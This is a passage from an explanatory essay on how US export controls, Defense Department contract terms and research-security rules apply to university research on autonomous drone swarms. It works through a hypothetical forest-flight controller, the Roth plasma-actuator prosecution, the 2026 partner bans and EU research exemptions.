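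Category 7 covers navigation equipment, as well as software and technology for some advanced flight control, such as fly-by-wire systems and those that reconfigure themselves after a fault. A laboratory therefore has to check its control software against both Category 7 and the drone entries in Category 9.

Military drones that are not on the Munitions List fall under 9A610, in the 600 series. Under the August guidance that Steptoe describes, an exporter should review a drone under 9A610 if its maker added even one minor feature for a military customer that it would not also include for civilian purposes.

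### Large drones and the missile regime

The missile technology controls come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement formed in 1987 that now has 35 member countries. The regime treats a large drone much like a cruise missile, since both can carry a heavy warhead a long way without a pilot. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* explains that exports of Category I systems, which can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, face a "strong presumption of denial".

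The United States has loosened its application of this rule in steps. In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat some Category I drones slower than 800 km an hour as Category II, which avoided the presumption. The Commerce Department put the change into its licensing rules in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests to export large drones case by case, much as it does for crewed fighter aircraft. Reuters (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

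The 2025 change makes it easier to get a licence but does not remove the need for one. Swarming controllers for uncrewed aircraft with a range of 300 km or more still carry a missile technology designation. The definition of range is broad because it assumes a one-way flight at the most efficient speed with no fuel reserve, and ignores limits such as the reach of the radio link. A research drone that never leaves the airfield can therefore have a range of hundreds of kilometres under this definition.

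### What counts as a swarm

Under the Munitions List entry's definition of swarming, drones must operate autonomously, without human input, and interact with each other to avoid collisions and fly in formations. They must also be able to adjust in flight to changes in the "operational/threat environment" or, "if weaponized", to coordinate their targeting.

Collision avoidance and formation flight are ordinary research topics, useful for surveying crops or searching for a lost hiker. On the most natural reading, neither is enough to make software a military item, because the word "and" joins them to the ability to adapt. For example, if each drone in a light show follows a path loaded before take-off, the drones fly in formation but do not interact.

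Whether software is a military item then depends largely on how the phrase "operational/threat environment" is read. A narrow reading covers only military conditions, such as a new air defence radar. It fits the purpose of the Munitions List and keeps farm equipment off it. On a broader reading, "operational" includes any change in working conditions, such as a gust of wind or the loss of a drone. Almost any competent group of autonomous drones would then qualify, because a group that cannot adapt to such changes will crash.

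The surrounding text gives the broad reading some support. The threat-adaptive entry in the same category refers to "hostile threats", so the drafters knew how to limit an entry to enemies. The words "if weaponized" also imply that the rest of the definition covers unarmed drones. But an unarmed military drone can face an enemy too, so those words do not settle what "operational" means. The narrow reading seems to me to fit the purpose better, but a cautious university would not rely on it without asking the State Department.

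The words "without human input" are also unclear. An operator usually chooses a destination and can order the drones to land. If that counts as human input, hardly any real system would qualify as a swarm, so the phrase more plausibly refers to the moment-to-moment interaction between drones.

### Three versions of the forest controller

Suppose the Ohio group builds three versions of its controller, and decides to sell each one instead of publishing it.

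In the simplest version, a single quadrotor avoids trees. The swarming entry doesn't apply because there are no other drones to coordinate with, and the threat-adaptive entry doesn't apply because trees are not hostile. The Commerce list is the plausible place for it. A drone built for forests will often disappear behind a trunk even if the operator walks behind it, so the group should probably assume that it is designed to fly out of sight and comes under 9A012. With a 20-minute battery and ordinary sensors, it would be in the lightest class. If it is outside 9A012 and every other entry, it is EAR99. Lawyers might disagree about whether it is 9A012 or EAR99, but the answer would make little difference for most destinations. The classification would be more open to dispute if the group had added a feature for an army customer, because 9A610 might then apply.

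The next version flies ten quadrotors that share their positions, avoid each other and hold a formation. When one fails, the others close the gap. If "operational/threat environment" is read narrowly, this is still a civilian system under the Commerce list. If it is read broadly, losing a drone changes the operational environment, so the controller is on the Munitions List. Showing that the group designed the system for forestry would not help, because the swarming entry does not depend on purpose. Removing the formation flying would help if the definition requires every element. A commodity jurisdiction request is worth the wait here, because the consequences of a wrong guess include unlicensed exports to the group's own students.

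In the last version, the group reroutes around hostile threats and divides targets among its members. If the drones carry weapons, both the controller and the aircraft are clearly on the Munitions List. If they are unarmed, the targeting clause does not apply, but the controller still falls under the threat-adaptive entry, and probably the swarming entry, because it responds to threats.

People can disagree over what counts as a threat or a target. The mathematics that assigns targets to drones can also assign missing hikers to rescue drones, and a system that only assigns hikers belongs with the ten-quadrotor version. Keeping the military version in simulation would not necessarily exempt it, because Category IX lists software that "can be used to model or simulate" battle management. A lawyer for the university would call the simulator a general planning tool, but the State Department might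 look at the scenarios that came with it.

### Free in a paper, controlled in a product

An algorithm that is not subject to export controls in a paper can still be controlled in a product. This is because classification depends mainly on what an item is and does, while the fundamental research exclusion depends on how researchers did the work and whether they share it.

Suppose the Ohio group had published the formation code for its ten quadrotors under the exclusion, and a company wanted to export a flight controller that runs it. If the swarming entry covers the controller, the company would need the State Department's approval, even though its foreign customer could download the same code for free. The company's unpublished test results and improvements would be technical data if they related directly to the controller.

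There is a reasonable case for this, although it looks odd. A working product includes tuning, testing and integration that a paper usually leaves out, which is close to the manufacturing know-how that Bucy's task force wanted to guard in 1976. The argument is weaker when the published repository already contains nearly everything a buyer needs.

Classification also determines how much a laboratory loses if it forfeits the exclusion. The loss is very small for the single quadrotor but large for a controller on the Munitions List, because foreign students could not see the controller's unpublished code without the State Department's approval or an exemption.

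Some Munitions List entries do depend on who paid for the work. Category VIII includes developmental aircraft that the Defense Department funds under agreements dated 16 April 2014 or later, along with parts specially designed for them. Similar entries cover electronics, navigation systems and underwater vessels. A developmental aircraft is excluded from the Category VIII entry if the funding agreement identifies it as being for both civil and military applications, so one sentence in a contract can move an ordinary research drone from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. This exception would not cover a swarming controller, because it does not apply to anything that another Munitions List entry describes.

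## Distribution statements and contract terms

A defence contract can stop a laboratory from publishing results that no export rule covers. If the federal agency funding the Ohio group's forest controller is part of the Defense Department, the department may have decided who can see the results before the group works out which government list covers the controller. The contract will bind the university to that decision.

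### Statements A to F

The Department of Defense marks its technical documents with a distribution statement, lettered A to F, that specifies who else may have a copy. Under the department's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023), the office that sponsored the work, not the researchers, chooses the statement. Only that office or a higher authority can allow wider distribution later. For statements B to E, the office must also give a reason from a fixed list of fourteen.

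| Statement | Who may receive the document | Permitted reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone | Approved for public release |
| B | Federal agencies | Thirteen, including proprietary information, test results and export control |
| C | Federal agencies and their contractors | Seven, including export control, critical technology and software documentation |
| D | The Defense Department and its contractors | The same seven as C |
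| E | Defense Department staff only | All fourteen, including direct military support |
| F | Whoever the sponsoring office approves | The standard wording gives none |

The department does not use F in its scientific and technical information programme, so a research group is unlikely to meet it.

Only Statement A lets a doctoral student put a thesis in an open library. A thesis marked C could go only to federal employees and to people who need it for work on a government contract or award, which would exclude most outside examiners. A speaker could present a conference paper marked D to Defense Department staff and contractors at a closed meeting, but would have to announce the marking. The rules also cover software, so code marked B through F cannot go in a public repository.

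A laboratory can sometimes limit how much of a document is restricted by splitting it. The department wants controlled material in a removable annex where possible, so a thesis on forest flight could be public while an appendix on a military aircraft stays restricted. If nobody marks a report, the department's technical library automatically treats it as Statement E.

### From basic research to development

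The department normally gives Statement A to "contracted fundamental research", which it defines partly by the budget activity that funds the work. Budget Activity 1, usually written 6.1, funds basic research, which is not aimed at a specific product. Budget Activity 2, or 6.2, funds applied research toward a recognised military need. Later budget activities fund development, such as building and testing prototypes.

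Suppose the Ohio professor starts with a theorem about when a group of robots can hold formation after losing a member. If 6.1 money pays for it, the work counts as fundamental whether a university or a company does it. The professor's group then gets 6.2 money to fly ten quadrotors between trees. That work counts as fundamental if the group does it on campus, but the same experiment at a company's site would not count. Finally, a company receives development money to fit the controller to an army drone and hires the group to fix problems. Neither part of the definition covers this work, so the group can no longer expect Statement A. It could still ask for its share to count as fundamental, because the department does not forbid fundamental research under other budgets.

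Restrictions can also apply earlier, while 6.2 research is still on campus, but only in "rare and exceptional circumstances" in which the work is likely to disclose how a military system performs, or a manufacturing technology that is unique and critical to defence. The contract must also record that the parties agreed to the restrictions.

The department set out these budget rules in a 1987 instruction on presenting papers at meetings, and restated them in a May 2010 memo to the armed services. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7* (2019), guidance from an association of universities and companies, quotes the memo at length. In the memo, the department told officials not to set up or manage fundamental research awards in ways that would bring them under export controls or restrict publication or foreign researchers, with "extremely rare" exceptions. It also extended earlier guidance to subcontracts,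 which matters because universities often receive defence money through a company.

The memo put President Reagan's 1985 directive into practice, but it is an instruction to officials. If a contracting officer overlooks it and issues a contract with a publication restriction, a university that signs has still accepted the restriction.

### The clause on disclosure

That restriction often comes from a standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7000. (The DFARS is the Defense Department's supplement to the federal government's contracting rules.) *Disclosure of Information* (2016), the text of the clause, bars a contractor from releasing any unclassified information about the contract outside its own organisation unless one of three conditions holds:

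- The contracting officer has approved the release in writing.
- The information was already public.
- The project involves no covered defence information, and the contracting officer has determined in writing that it is fundamental research.

The Department of Defense (2013) revised the clause to deal with fundamental research, following guidance from one of its under secretaries. The department requires a contractor that needs approval to apply at least ten business days before the planned release.

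The clause does not mention foreigners or export lists, so it would cover even a blog post about a quadrotor that anyone could legally ship to Brazil. It also affects export control status, because the contracting officer's power to refuse publication is a specific national security control under the EAR. A university that accepts the clause without a written determination that the work is fundamental therefore risks losing the fundamental research exclusion. The professor's judgment is not enough, because the clause requires the determination to come from the contracting officer.

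### Controlled unclassified information and CMMC

The "covered defence information" in the clause is, roughly, controlled unclassified information (CUI) that a contractor receives or produces for the department. CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to protect. For a robotics laboratory, the most relevant category is controlled technical information, which has a military or space application and is subject to limits on access or release. This category has the same exclusions as ITAR technical data.

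A laboratory that holds controlled unclassified information (CUI) has to secure its computers to a federal standard. The Department of Defense checks this through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 1 covers basic federal contract information. Level 2, for CUI, has 110 requirements, and Level 3 adds 24 more for the most valuable CUI, according to CU Boulder's *CMMC Requirements*. Meeting them would be hard for a group that shares servers with visitors and keeps its code open to its whole academic department.

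These requirements mostly do not apply to fundamental research. EDUCAUSE Review's *DFARS Changes to Integrate CMMC Requirements Effective November 10* (2025) explains that such research typically involves neither federal contract information nor CUI. But COGR, an association of research universities, notes that under the department's final rule, if the department decides that research meets the definition of CUI, the security requirements apply "regardless of whether the contractor's work is fundamental research".

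This is hard to reconcile with the disclosure clause, under which fundamental research by definition cannot involve covered defence information. An official who finds CUI in a project may in effect have determined that the affected part is not fundamental. A university can't be sure of that, so the University of Alabama at Birmingham tells researchers in its *Research security guidance* not to assume a blanket exemption. CU Boulder treats a Level 2 or 3 requirement as a sign that a project may not be fundamental research.

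CMMC began to appear in contracts in November 2025, and many contractors handling CUI were to need a certificate from an outside assessor from November 2026. In July 2026 the department suspended that deadline and set up a task force to cut the programme's costs (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026). By September the task force had received more than 1,100 responses, and more than half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October it had outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). Contractors must still assess their own security during the pause, and the government continues its own evaluations, so a laboratory still has to protect CUI.

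### Public release and export licences

A public-release approval and an export licence permit different things, though researchers sometimes treat them as interchangeable. In a public-release review, the Department of Defense decides whether information can be made public. Its Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review handles some requests, and public affairs staff elsewhere in the department handle others. The department exempts the results of unclassified fundamental research from this review, unless a statute, regulation or executive order requires review.

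The State or Commerce Department issues export licences, which allow particular transfers to particular recipients. The information stays controlled afterwards, so if the Indian student obtained a licence to read restricted flight logs, the group still could not post them online. Approval to publish a paper based on the logs would not let the student see the parts of the logs that the group left out of the paper.

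The two processes meet when the responsible agency approves a paper for release. Under the ITAR, approved release is one way for information to enter the public domain, so clearing a paper can end ITAR control over its contents. The Department of Defense therefore forbids Statement A on anything that contains export-controlled technical information. A reviewer who finds such information must refuse release or ask the authors to remove it.

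Government approval for public release is useful to companies, which cannot use the ITAR's exclusion for university research. A company doing 6.1 (basic) research can normally expect Distribution Statement A, and a document that properly carries that statement has the government's approval.

### The contract in the Roth case

Most of these terms appear in the prosecution of John Reece Roth, the Tennessee professor whose Chinese student saw reports on plasma actuators for drones. The Sixth Circuit recounts that in October 2003 the Air Force asked for proposals to design the actuators in Phase I and test them in a wind tunnel and on a non-military aircraft in Phase II. Roth owned a minority share of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, the company that won both phases, and one of its principals, Daniel Sherman, was his former student.

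Around the start of Phase I in May 2004, Sherman told Roth that 6.2 money would pay for the project, which Roth knew implied export controls. According to the *Government's Trial Brief*, which the U.S. Attorney's Office filed in August 2008, Roth sent the company a plan in October 2004 that divided Phase II between two graduate students and noted that the project was export controlled. The company then told the Air Force that it was not proposing to use any non-US citizens.

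The university joined Phase II through a subcontract, Task Order 102. Its signature page cited an Air Force clause, 5352.227-9000, titled "Export-Controlled Data Restrictions". Roth signed directly below it on 29 April 2005, according to Mackie's *Export Control Laws, Technical Data and Academic Research Projects*, a set of slides by one of the prosecutors. GE Aerospace (2014) reproduces a 2009 version of the clause for its own suppliers. Under that version, a contractor needs an export licence and the contracting officer's written approval before giving a foreign person access to any equipment or technical data from the contract. The contractor must also supply the person's name and country, and subcontracts must include the same restrictions.

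More clearly than any other term, this clause took the university's work out of the fundamental research exclusion. Under the ITAR, government-funded research is not fundamental if specific access and dissemination controls apply to the results, and the clause imposed such controls. The Phase II contract also identified the quarterly reports, the test plan and the final report as export controlled.

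The 6.2 funding is weaker evidence. Mackie's slides describe 6.2 (applied) research as subject to export controls, but under the department's budget rules, which already applied in 2005, applied research on a university campus normally counts as fundamental. The university could have asked the Air Force to treat its share of the work as fundamental. The request might well have failed, because data on how to steer a military drone comes close to falling under the exception for work that discloses how a military system performs.

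### From the first reports to the trip to China

The students started work in May 2005, with Truman Bonds, the American, at the company and Xin Dai, the Chinese student, at the university. The separation lasted about two months, until the company, with Roth's consent, told Bonds in July to start sending weekly reports to Dai. That autumn the company installed a "Force Stand", an instrument built for the project to measure the force an actuator produced, in the university laboratory. Dai used it routinely, and an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, saw a demonstration.

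In spring 2006 Roth wanted Nourgostar to replace Dai, who was about to graduate. The company refused, so Roth took the matter to the university, where it reached Robin Witherspoon, the export control officer. Roth told Witherspoon that the project was military but its subject was in the public domain. Witherspoon disagreed, emailed Roth the text of the clause on 8 May, and warned Roth not to disclose anything from Phase II in China. The company's managers gave Roth a similar warning four days later.

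Roth went to China anyway with a paper copy of a weekly report. While there, he had Dai email a draft paper containing Phase II data to a Chinese professor's account. When Roth returned, customs officers in Detroit found the weekly report and a printout of Witherspoon's email, which included the clause.

Roth and Dai had written the draft for the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Their intention to publish it did not lift the contract's restrictions on who could have the data. In November 2006 the dean of engineering told Roth that he would need the university's approval to present Dai's results, which he never received. The following August, Roth emailed the draft to Nourgostar.

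### The counts and the appeal

The fifteen export counts covered:

- six weekly reports and two quarterly reports that Dai received in Knoxville;
- three documents that Roth took to China, one on paper and two in electronic form;
- the draft paper that Dai emailed to China;
- Dai's work with the Force Stand and its demonstration to Nourgostar, a count each;
- the draft paper that Roth emailed to Nourgostar.

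Prosecutors added a conspiracy count and a wire fraud count, on the theory that Roth had deprived the university of an employee's honest services. The company pleaded guilty to ten export counts. Sherman pleaded guilty to conspiracy and testified at the trial.

Roth made three arguments on appeal. The first was that the actuators were not yet military, which the court rejected because the project's final aim was military. The second was that "wilfully" in the Arms Export Control Act required the jury to acquit unless it found that he knew the items were on the Munitions List. A 1987 Eighth Circuit decision gave this some support, but several other appeals courts had required only knowledge that the export was unlawful.

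The Sixth Circuit joined those courts. It relied on *Bryan v. United States* (1998), in which the Supreme Court held that an unlicensed gun dealer need only have known that the dealing was illegal. The Supreme Court had required more knowledge for tax and banking offences because those laws are technical enough to trap people who think they are doing nothing wrong. The Sixth Circuit saw no such danger in defence exports, which it said required educated people with unusual access to military systems. Whether that describes a graduate laboratory is debatable, but Roth was poorly placed to dispute it because he had received several explicit warnings.

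The standard still protects honest mistakes, such as a professor's sincere misreading of a contract. The trial judge had told the jury that negligence, accident or "a good faith belief that the conduct was lawful" was not enough to convict. A professor who had been carrying a copy of the relevant clause would find it harder to claim such a mistake.

Roth's third argument concerned export-controlled information from Boeing in a funding proposal on the laptop. He had never opened the file and claimed not to have known what was in it. The court found enough circumstantial evidence that he had known, partly because he and Sherman had discussed the Boeing information and the proposal used essentially the same technology as Phase II.

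The fundamental research exclusion was not at issue in the appeal, so the decision sets no precedent on how far the exclusion reaches. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2011, as Export Law Blog's *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth Appeal* (2011) reported. According to Kidwell's *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, Roth began the four-year sentence only after the appeals ended and left prison in February 2015. Kidwell, a historian for the Air Force's investigators, describes Roth's conviction as the first for a deemed export.

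### Warnings and boilerplate

Roth's case is good evidence that researchers can learn of restrictions from contract terms before they start. Roth signed the page containing the restriction a month before the students began. A year later, Witherspoon could quote it instead of arguing about whether a plasma actuator was a military component. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Export-Controlled Items* (2010) similarly justifies its standard export clause as a way to address duties that contractors already have under the EAR and ITAR.

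The same terms can also apply to research that does not need them. The disclosure clause requires each contractor to include a similar requirement in its subcontracts, and a subcontractor must submit requests for approval through the main contractor. A university may therefore have to persuade a company to ask an official for permission to publish a paper in which the company has no interest. If the company's lawyers copy every clause from the main contract, the university's part of the work can lose the fundamental research exclusion even though nobody at the Defense Department considered it sensitive.

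Caution adds to the problem. UIDP lists the standard export clause among those that could cause a university to lose the exclusion, although under the EAR a general reminder to obey export law does not. SC Media reported that contractors have also complained to the department about its offices marking CUI inconsistently. These complaints and readings of contract wording do not show how many projects have lost the exclusion needlessly.

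Warnings are easiest to justify for a clause like the one in Roth's subcontract, which came with a particular military project and a list of controlled reports. They are much harder to justify for a clause included by default, because a researcher who sees the same warning on every contract learns little from it.

Universities have the best chance of changing these clauses before anyone signs. UIDP advises them to raise the clauses early, so that a company can ask its federal sponsor for different terms before accepting the award. For the Ohio group, the most useful change would be a written determination that its part of the project is fundamental research, while the company's development work stays under the stricter terms.

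## Limits on research partners

A written determination that its work is fundamental would let the Ohio group publish its results but not choose its research partners freely. The federal government increasingly limits who may help produce research while leaving its publication unrestricted. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* contrasts such measures with classification, which controls the information itself.

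Exporters generally need a licence to send anything subject to the EAR to an organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Beihang University in Beijing has been on the list since 2001 because of its work on rockets and uncrewed aircraft, according to *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China. But under the fundamental research exclusion, an American professor could write an open paper on drone swarms with a Beihang colleague without a licence. The new limits mostly close this gap in export law through the terms of federal funding.

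### Screening, lists and award conditions

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has reviewed fundamental research proposals for foreign ties since 2023. According to Crowell & Moring's *New US Department of Defense Policy Imposes Security Reviews*, the department selects proposals on technical merit before it considers security. A proposal can fail the review even if the university fully complies with export law.

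The current version is a decision matrix from the Department of War (2026). It applies to the principal investigator and others who are essential to a project, and considers four things:

- participation in "malign" foreign talent programmes, such as those that pay researchers to pass on unpublished work or hide an affiliation;
- funding from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea;
- patents on government-funded work that the researcher filed abroad first;
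- ties to organisations on US government lists.

Most of these count for five years. If the Ohio professor wrote a paper with a Beihang researcher three years ago, the department would require risk-reduction measures that officials choose case by case, but it could not reject the proposal solely because of the co-authorship. If the professor proposed to work with Beihang on the new project, the department would have to refuse.

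Three of the lists matter most to universities. The first two take their names from sections of annual defence acts.

| List | Whom it names | Its own legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1286 | Universities and institutes, mainly in China, Russia and Iran | No defence money for fundamental research with them |
| Section 1260H | Chinese military companies operating in the United States | No defence contracts with them |
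| Entity List | Foreign organisations that the Commerce Department considers a risk | Exports to them need a licence |

An agency can also limit research partners through the terms of its awards. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorises it or the FBI certifies it. Universities must certify that they comply. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), NASA treats a paper written only by American and Chinese institutions as bilateral, but may allow one that also has authors from a third country. Adding a German co-author could therefore make a project permissible, even if the Chinese partner learned just as much from it.

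A university that follows the department's matrix can probably keep the exclusion, although the EAR's examples do not cover this case. A limit on non-US citizens can forfeit the exclusion, but the matrix restricts partners by institution rather than citizenship. It also still describes the affected work as fundamental research, in the words of President Reagan's 1985 directive.

### What the committee counted

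*Fox in the Henhouse* supplied the figures behind most of the 2026 changes. The committee's staff searched a commercial publications database and found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Defense Department funding or support and involved a Chinese partner. They then investigated the Chinese institutions and authors, mainly in Chinese-language sources, and counted more than 700 of the papers as work with China's "defense research and industrial base".

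That category includes military bodies, state-owned arms companies and laboratories with a defence designation. It also includes every university that China's defence industry agency helps to run, including large general universities such as Shanghai Jiao Tong and Sun Yat-sen. A paper on any subject can therefore count because of where a co-author works. An acknowledgement of American funding does not show that the Chinese partner received any of it.

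The figures from the House Select Committee on China also vary. The report refers to more than 300 grants. The accompanying press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), gives about 800 defence-linked papers and $2.5 billion in funding. The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* mentions some 700 grants. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* later put the total at about 2,400 papers. The dollar figure appears to be the full value of the grants, which may have paid for much else. The paper count is good evidence that joint papers were common, but it is a poor measure of how much military knowledge passed through them.

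### From a memo to a ban

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, responded with a memo. The House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026) dates it 9 December 2025, while the department's matrix gives 7 January 2026. Michael ordered damage assessments of selected cases from the committee's reports, to begin within 45 days. He also barred fundamental research awards to companies on the 1260H list and set up a shared repository of risk reviews. The repository addressed a complaint in *Fox in the Henhouse* that branches of the department did not share their assessments even when reviewing the same person.

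The Department of Defense released its updated risk matrix on 9 March 2026, to take effect within 60 days, according to the University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix* (2026). Universities may no longer use defence money for fundamental research that involves collaborating with an organisation on any of 13 government lists, working with its employees or using its equipment. Congress had required this only for the Section 1286 list. The department added the other twelve by policy, so a later administration could remove them without a vote in Congress.

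The matrix defines a banned collaboration as one identified in the research proposal. It is less clear what happens if the Ohio professor starts working with a Beihang researcher after winning the grant. The committee had complained in 2025 that the department did not monitor awards after making them.

In late July 2026 the Department of War expanded the Section 1286 list to 130 institutions, according to *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* names Beihang and the Shenyang Institute of Automation, a robotics centre, but also Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading general universities. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of politicising scientific cooperation. China Daily also reported that American universities were unsure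 whether co-authorship alone would count as collaboration. Under the matrix, co-authorship alone is not sufficient grounds for denying funding.

The National Science Foundation, a major funder of civilian robotics, announced a similar policy that month. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that the agency was moving from case-by-case approval to a full ban. Its senior researchers would also be unable to hold posts at listed organisations or take research support from them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). A group that avoids defence money because of its conditions would therefore face much the same limits on partners.

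Peck (2026) reports in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that the Department of War also audited 30 universities after ordering them to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding. On 19 October the House Select Committee on China announced that the audits had ended more than 80 collaborations. Newsroom America (2026) described these as "termination-related actions", so the total could include several steps against one partnership.

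### The bill in Congress

The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, first tried to legislate a ban in 2025 with the SAFE Research Act. According to Zhang (2025), in *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties*, the act would have denied federal research money to people with ties to a "hostile foreign entity", in most cases until five years after those ties ended. The House passed it as part of the annual defence bill, but the final bill left it out.

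Its successor is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), introduced in both chambers that May. It restricts what researchers do with federal money instead of penalising them for their other ties. In other respects it is broader than the department's ban, since it would apply to every federal agency and to everyone who works on an award, including students. It also counts co-authorship as collaboration.

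Sharing data or giving access to software would also count as collaboration. A public code repository gives access to everyone, including Beihang. Publishing code is probably not a collaboration "with" anyone, but the bill does not say so, and a cautious university might hesitate to publish. Agency heads could waive the ban for national security, or for an essential purpose they could not reasonably achieve otherwise, and would have to notify Congress within 30 days. The bill had not become law by 19 October 2026, when the committee was still urging Congress to pass it.

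### The paper and the know-how

Opponents of these limits argue that barring a Chinese co-author from a paper on swarm control keeps nothing from China if anyone will soon be able to download it. *From Ph.D. to PLA*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, says one university's lawyers told the committee that all of the university's research money from security agencies went to work "deemed fundamental or open". Two university associations also argued in 2025 that joint work shows Americans where China is already ahead, Zhang reported.

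The committee's staff reply in *Research Security for America's Future in Space* that a paper contains only part of what a partner learns from a project. The partner also learns which experiments failed and how the team tuned its equipment, and sees results before publication. Its students may train alongside the American group. Some open research later grows into a classified programme, and by then the partner understands the foundations. The staff add that Chinese institutions would not pursue joint laboratories and visiting posts so eagerly if the papers were enough. This last point is weaker, because institutions also seek these arrangements for prestige, which the staff list among the benefits.

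The main argument is similar to what the intelligence agencies told Corson's panel in 1982. It applies better to some projects than others, as three autonomy papers in *Fox in the Henhouse* show.

The first, from 2025, concerns Markov decision processes, a mathematical way to choose a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. Its authors came from Beihang, Shanghai Jiao Tong and two American universities. One of the Navy grants that funded it was for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems", which sounds much closer to a weapon than the paper does. If the main results are theorems, readers need the proofs to check them, so the paper should leave out little practical know-how. A barred co-author would mainly lose early access and a working relationship. The same is largely true of a 2023 paper by researchers at Michigan and Beihang on how to search for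 moving targets with a strategy fixed in advance.

The other 2023 paper, on how robot swarms organise themselves into formations, fits the staff's argument better. One Beihang co-author had been secretary-general of a military working committee. If the team tested real robots, it would have learned much about radio delays and faulty sensors that is rarely published. But the staff infer the military value of all three papers from their subjects, their funding and the partners' other work. They do not identify any unpublished know-how that was shared.

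Suppose a Beihang group joins the Ohio project and talks to the team every week. The paper reports that ten quadrotors crossed the forest, but the Beihang group also learns about the forty settings that made them crash. A partner ban protects that knowledge, but it protects much less if the Ohio group publishes its flight logs and failed settings along with the code. The staff's case for a ban is therefore strongest for hands-on work with hardware and weakest for groups that already publish nearly everything.

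The committee has better evidence from other fields. It obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering that credits a 12-year partnership with an American professor with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons. Such evidence rarely comes from the recipient, although institutions have reason to exaggerate their achievements. In another case, a Chinese doctoral student allegedly passed Duke University's unpublished research on cloaking materials to China after encouraging a collaboration with a Chinese laboratory. The current matrix might not have flagged the student, because it screens only essential personnel and does not count being a student as an affiliation.

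In October 2026 the House Select Committee on China released *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) with more than 700 pages of National Science Foundation investigation records. The records document undisclosed Chinese positions and pay. They are a good reason to enforce disclosure rules, but they do not show what information properly disclosed collaborations pass to China.

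### Scientists of Chinese descent

The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, warned Congress in 2025 that overly broad rules could lead to arbitrary or biased enforcement. Its director, Gisela Perez Kusakawa, argued that the burden would fall mostly on Asian American researchers, particularly those of Chinese descent, who have been "scapegoated time and time again".

The committee answers that the rules target conduct and affiliations, not ethnicity, and that the Chinese government seeks out ethnic Chinese scholars overseas to acquire technology. NASA's guidance supports the first point, since it lets Chinese citizens work on its grants if they have no ties to Chinese state institutions. The second point explains why investigators might look at these scholars, but it doesn't show that the investigators will treat them fairly.

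A rule that never mentions ethnicity can still affect some groups much more than others. The matrix covers affiliations from the past five years, including postdoctoral posts, and uses the lists in force at the time of the review. Shanghai Jiao Tong was added to the Section 1286 list only in 2026, but a scientist who left a postdoctoral job there in 2023 would now trigger extra measures on a defence grant, while a colleague who spent the same years in Munich would not.

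## Research exemptions outside the United States

The Ohio group's foreign partners have to follow their own countries' export laws, which can delay a paper that the group itself could publish freely. Many of these laws take their wording from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries, including the United States, agree on common lists of military and dual-use items. The arrangement has no legal force of its own, so its members write the lists into their own laws, and they differ in how they apply them.

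### The Wassenaar notes

A note in the Wassenaar dual-use list exempts technology "in the public domain", "basic scientific research" and the minimum information necessary for a patent application. Global Affairs Canada's 2024 guide to Canadian export controls includes all three exemptions, and the Australian Government's 2021 control list includes the first two. The exemptions are also part of EU law, because the EU's *List of Dual-Use Items* implements the Wassenaar controls.

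*Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's non-binding guidance for researchers, defines basic scientific research as theoretical or experimental work that mainly seeks to understand how something works, rather than to achieve "a specific practical aim or objective". It defines technology as being in the public domain once someone has made it available without restricting its further dissemination.

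Unlike the American exclusion, which also covers applied research, the exemption for basic research depends on the purpose of the work. A theorem about when robots can hold a formation might qualify, but a controller that gets ten quadrotors through a forest probably would not, because its aim is practical. The public domain exemption does not cover new results, because nobody has released them yet.

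A paper needs an exemption only if its technology is on the control list, and most technology is not. Even for listed technology, the controls cover only information that is "required", meaning peculiarly responsible for reaching the listed performance. The Commission's guidance gives the example of a converter chip that is controlled if it combines 16-bit resolution with a speed of more than 65 million samples a second. A document that explains only how to reach the speed is not controlled, because it leaves out how to reach the resolution.

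### The European Union

Under Regulation 2021/821, anyone who decides to send listed technology out of the EU, whether a researcher or a university, needs a licence from a national authority. Putting the technology online for people outside the EU also counts as an export. If a publisher is outside the EU, the last person in the EU who decides to send the manuscript must apply for the licence.

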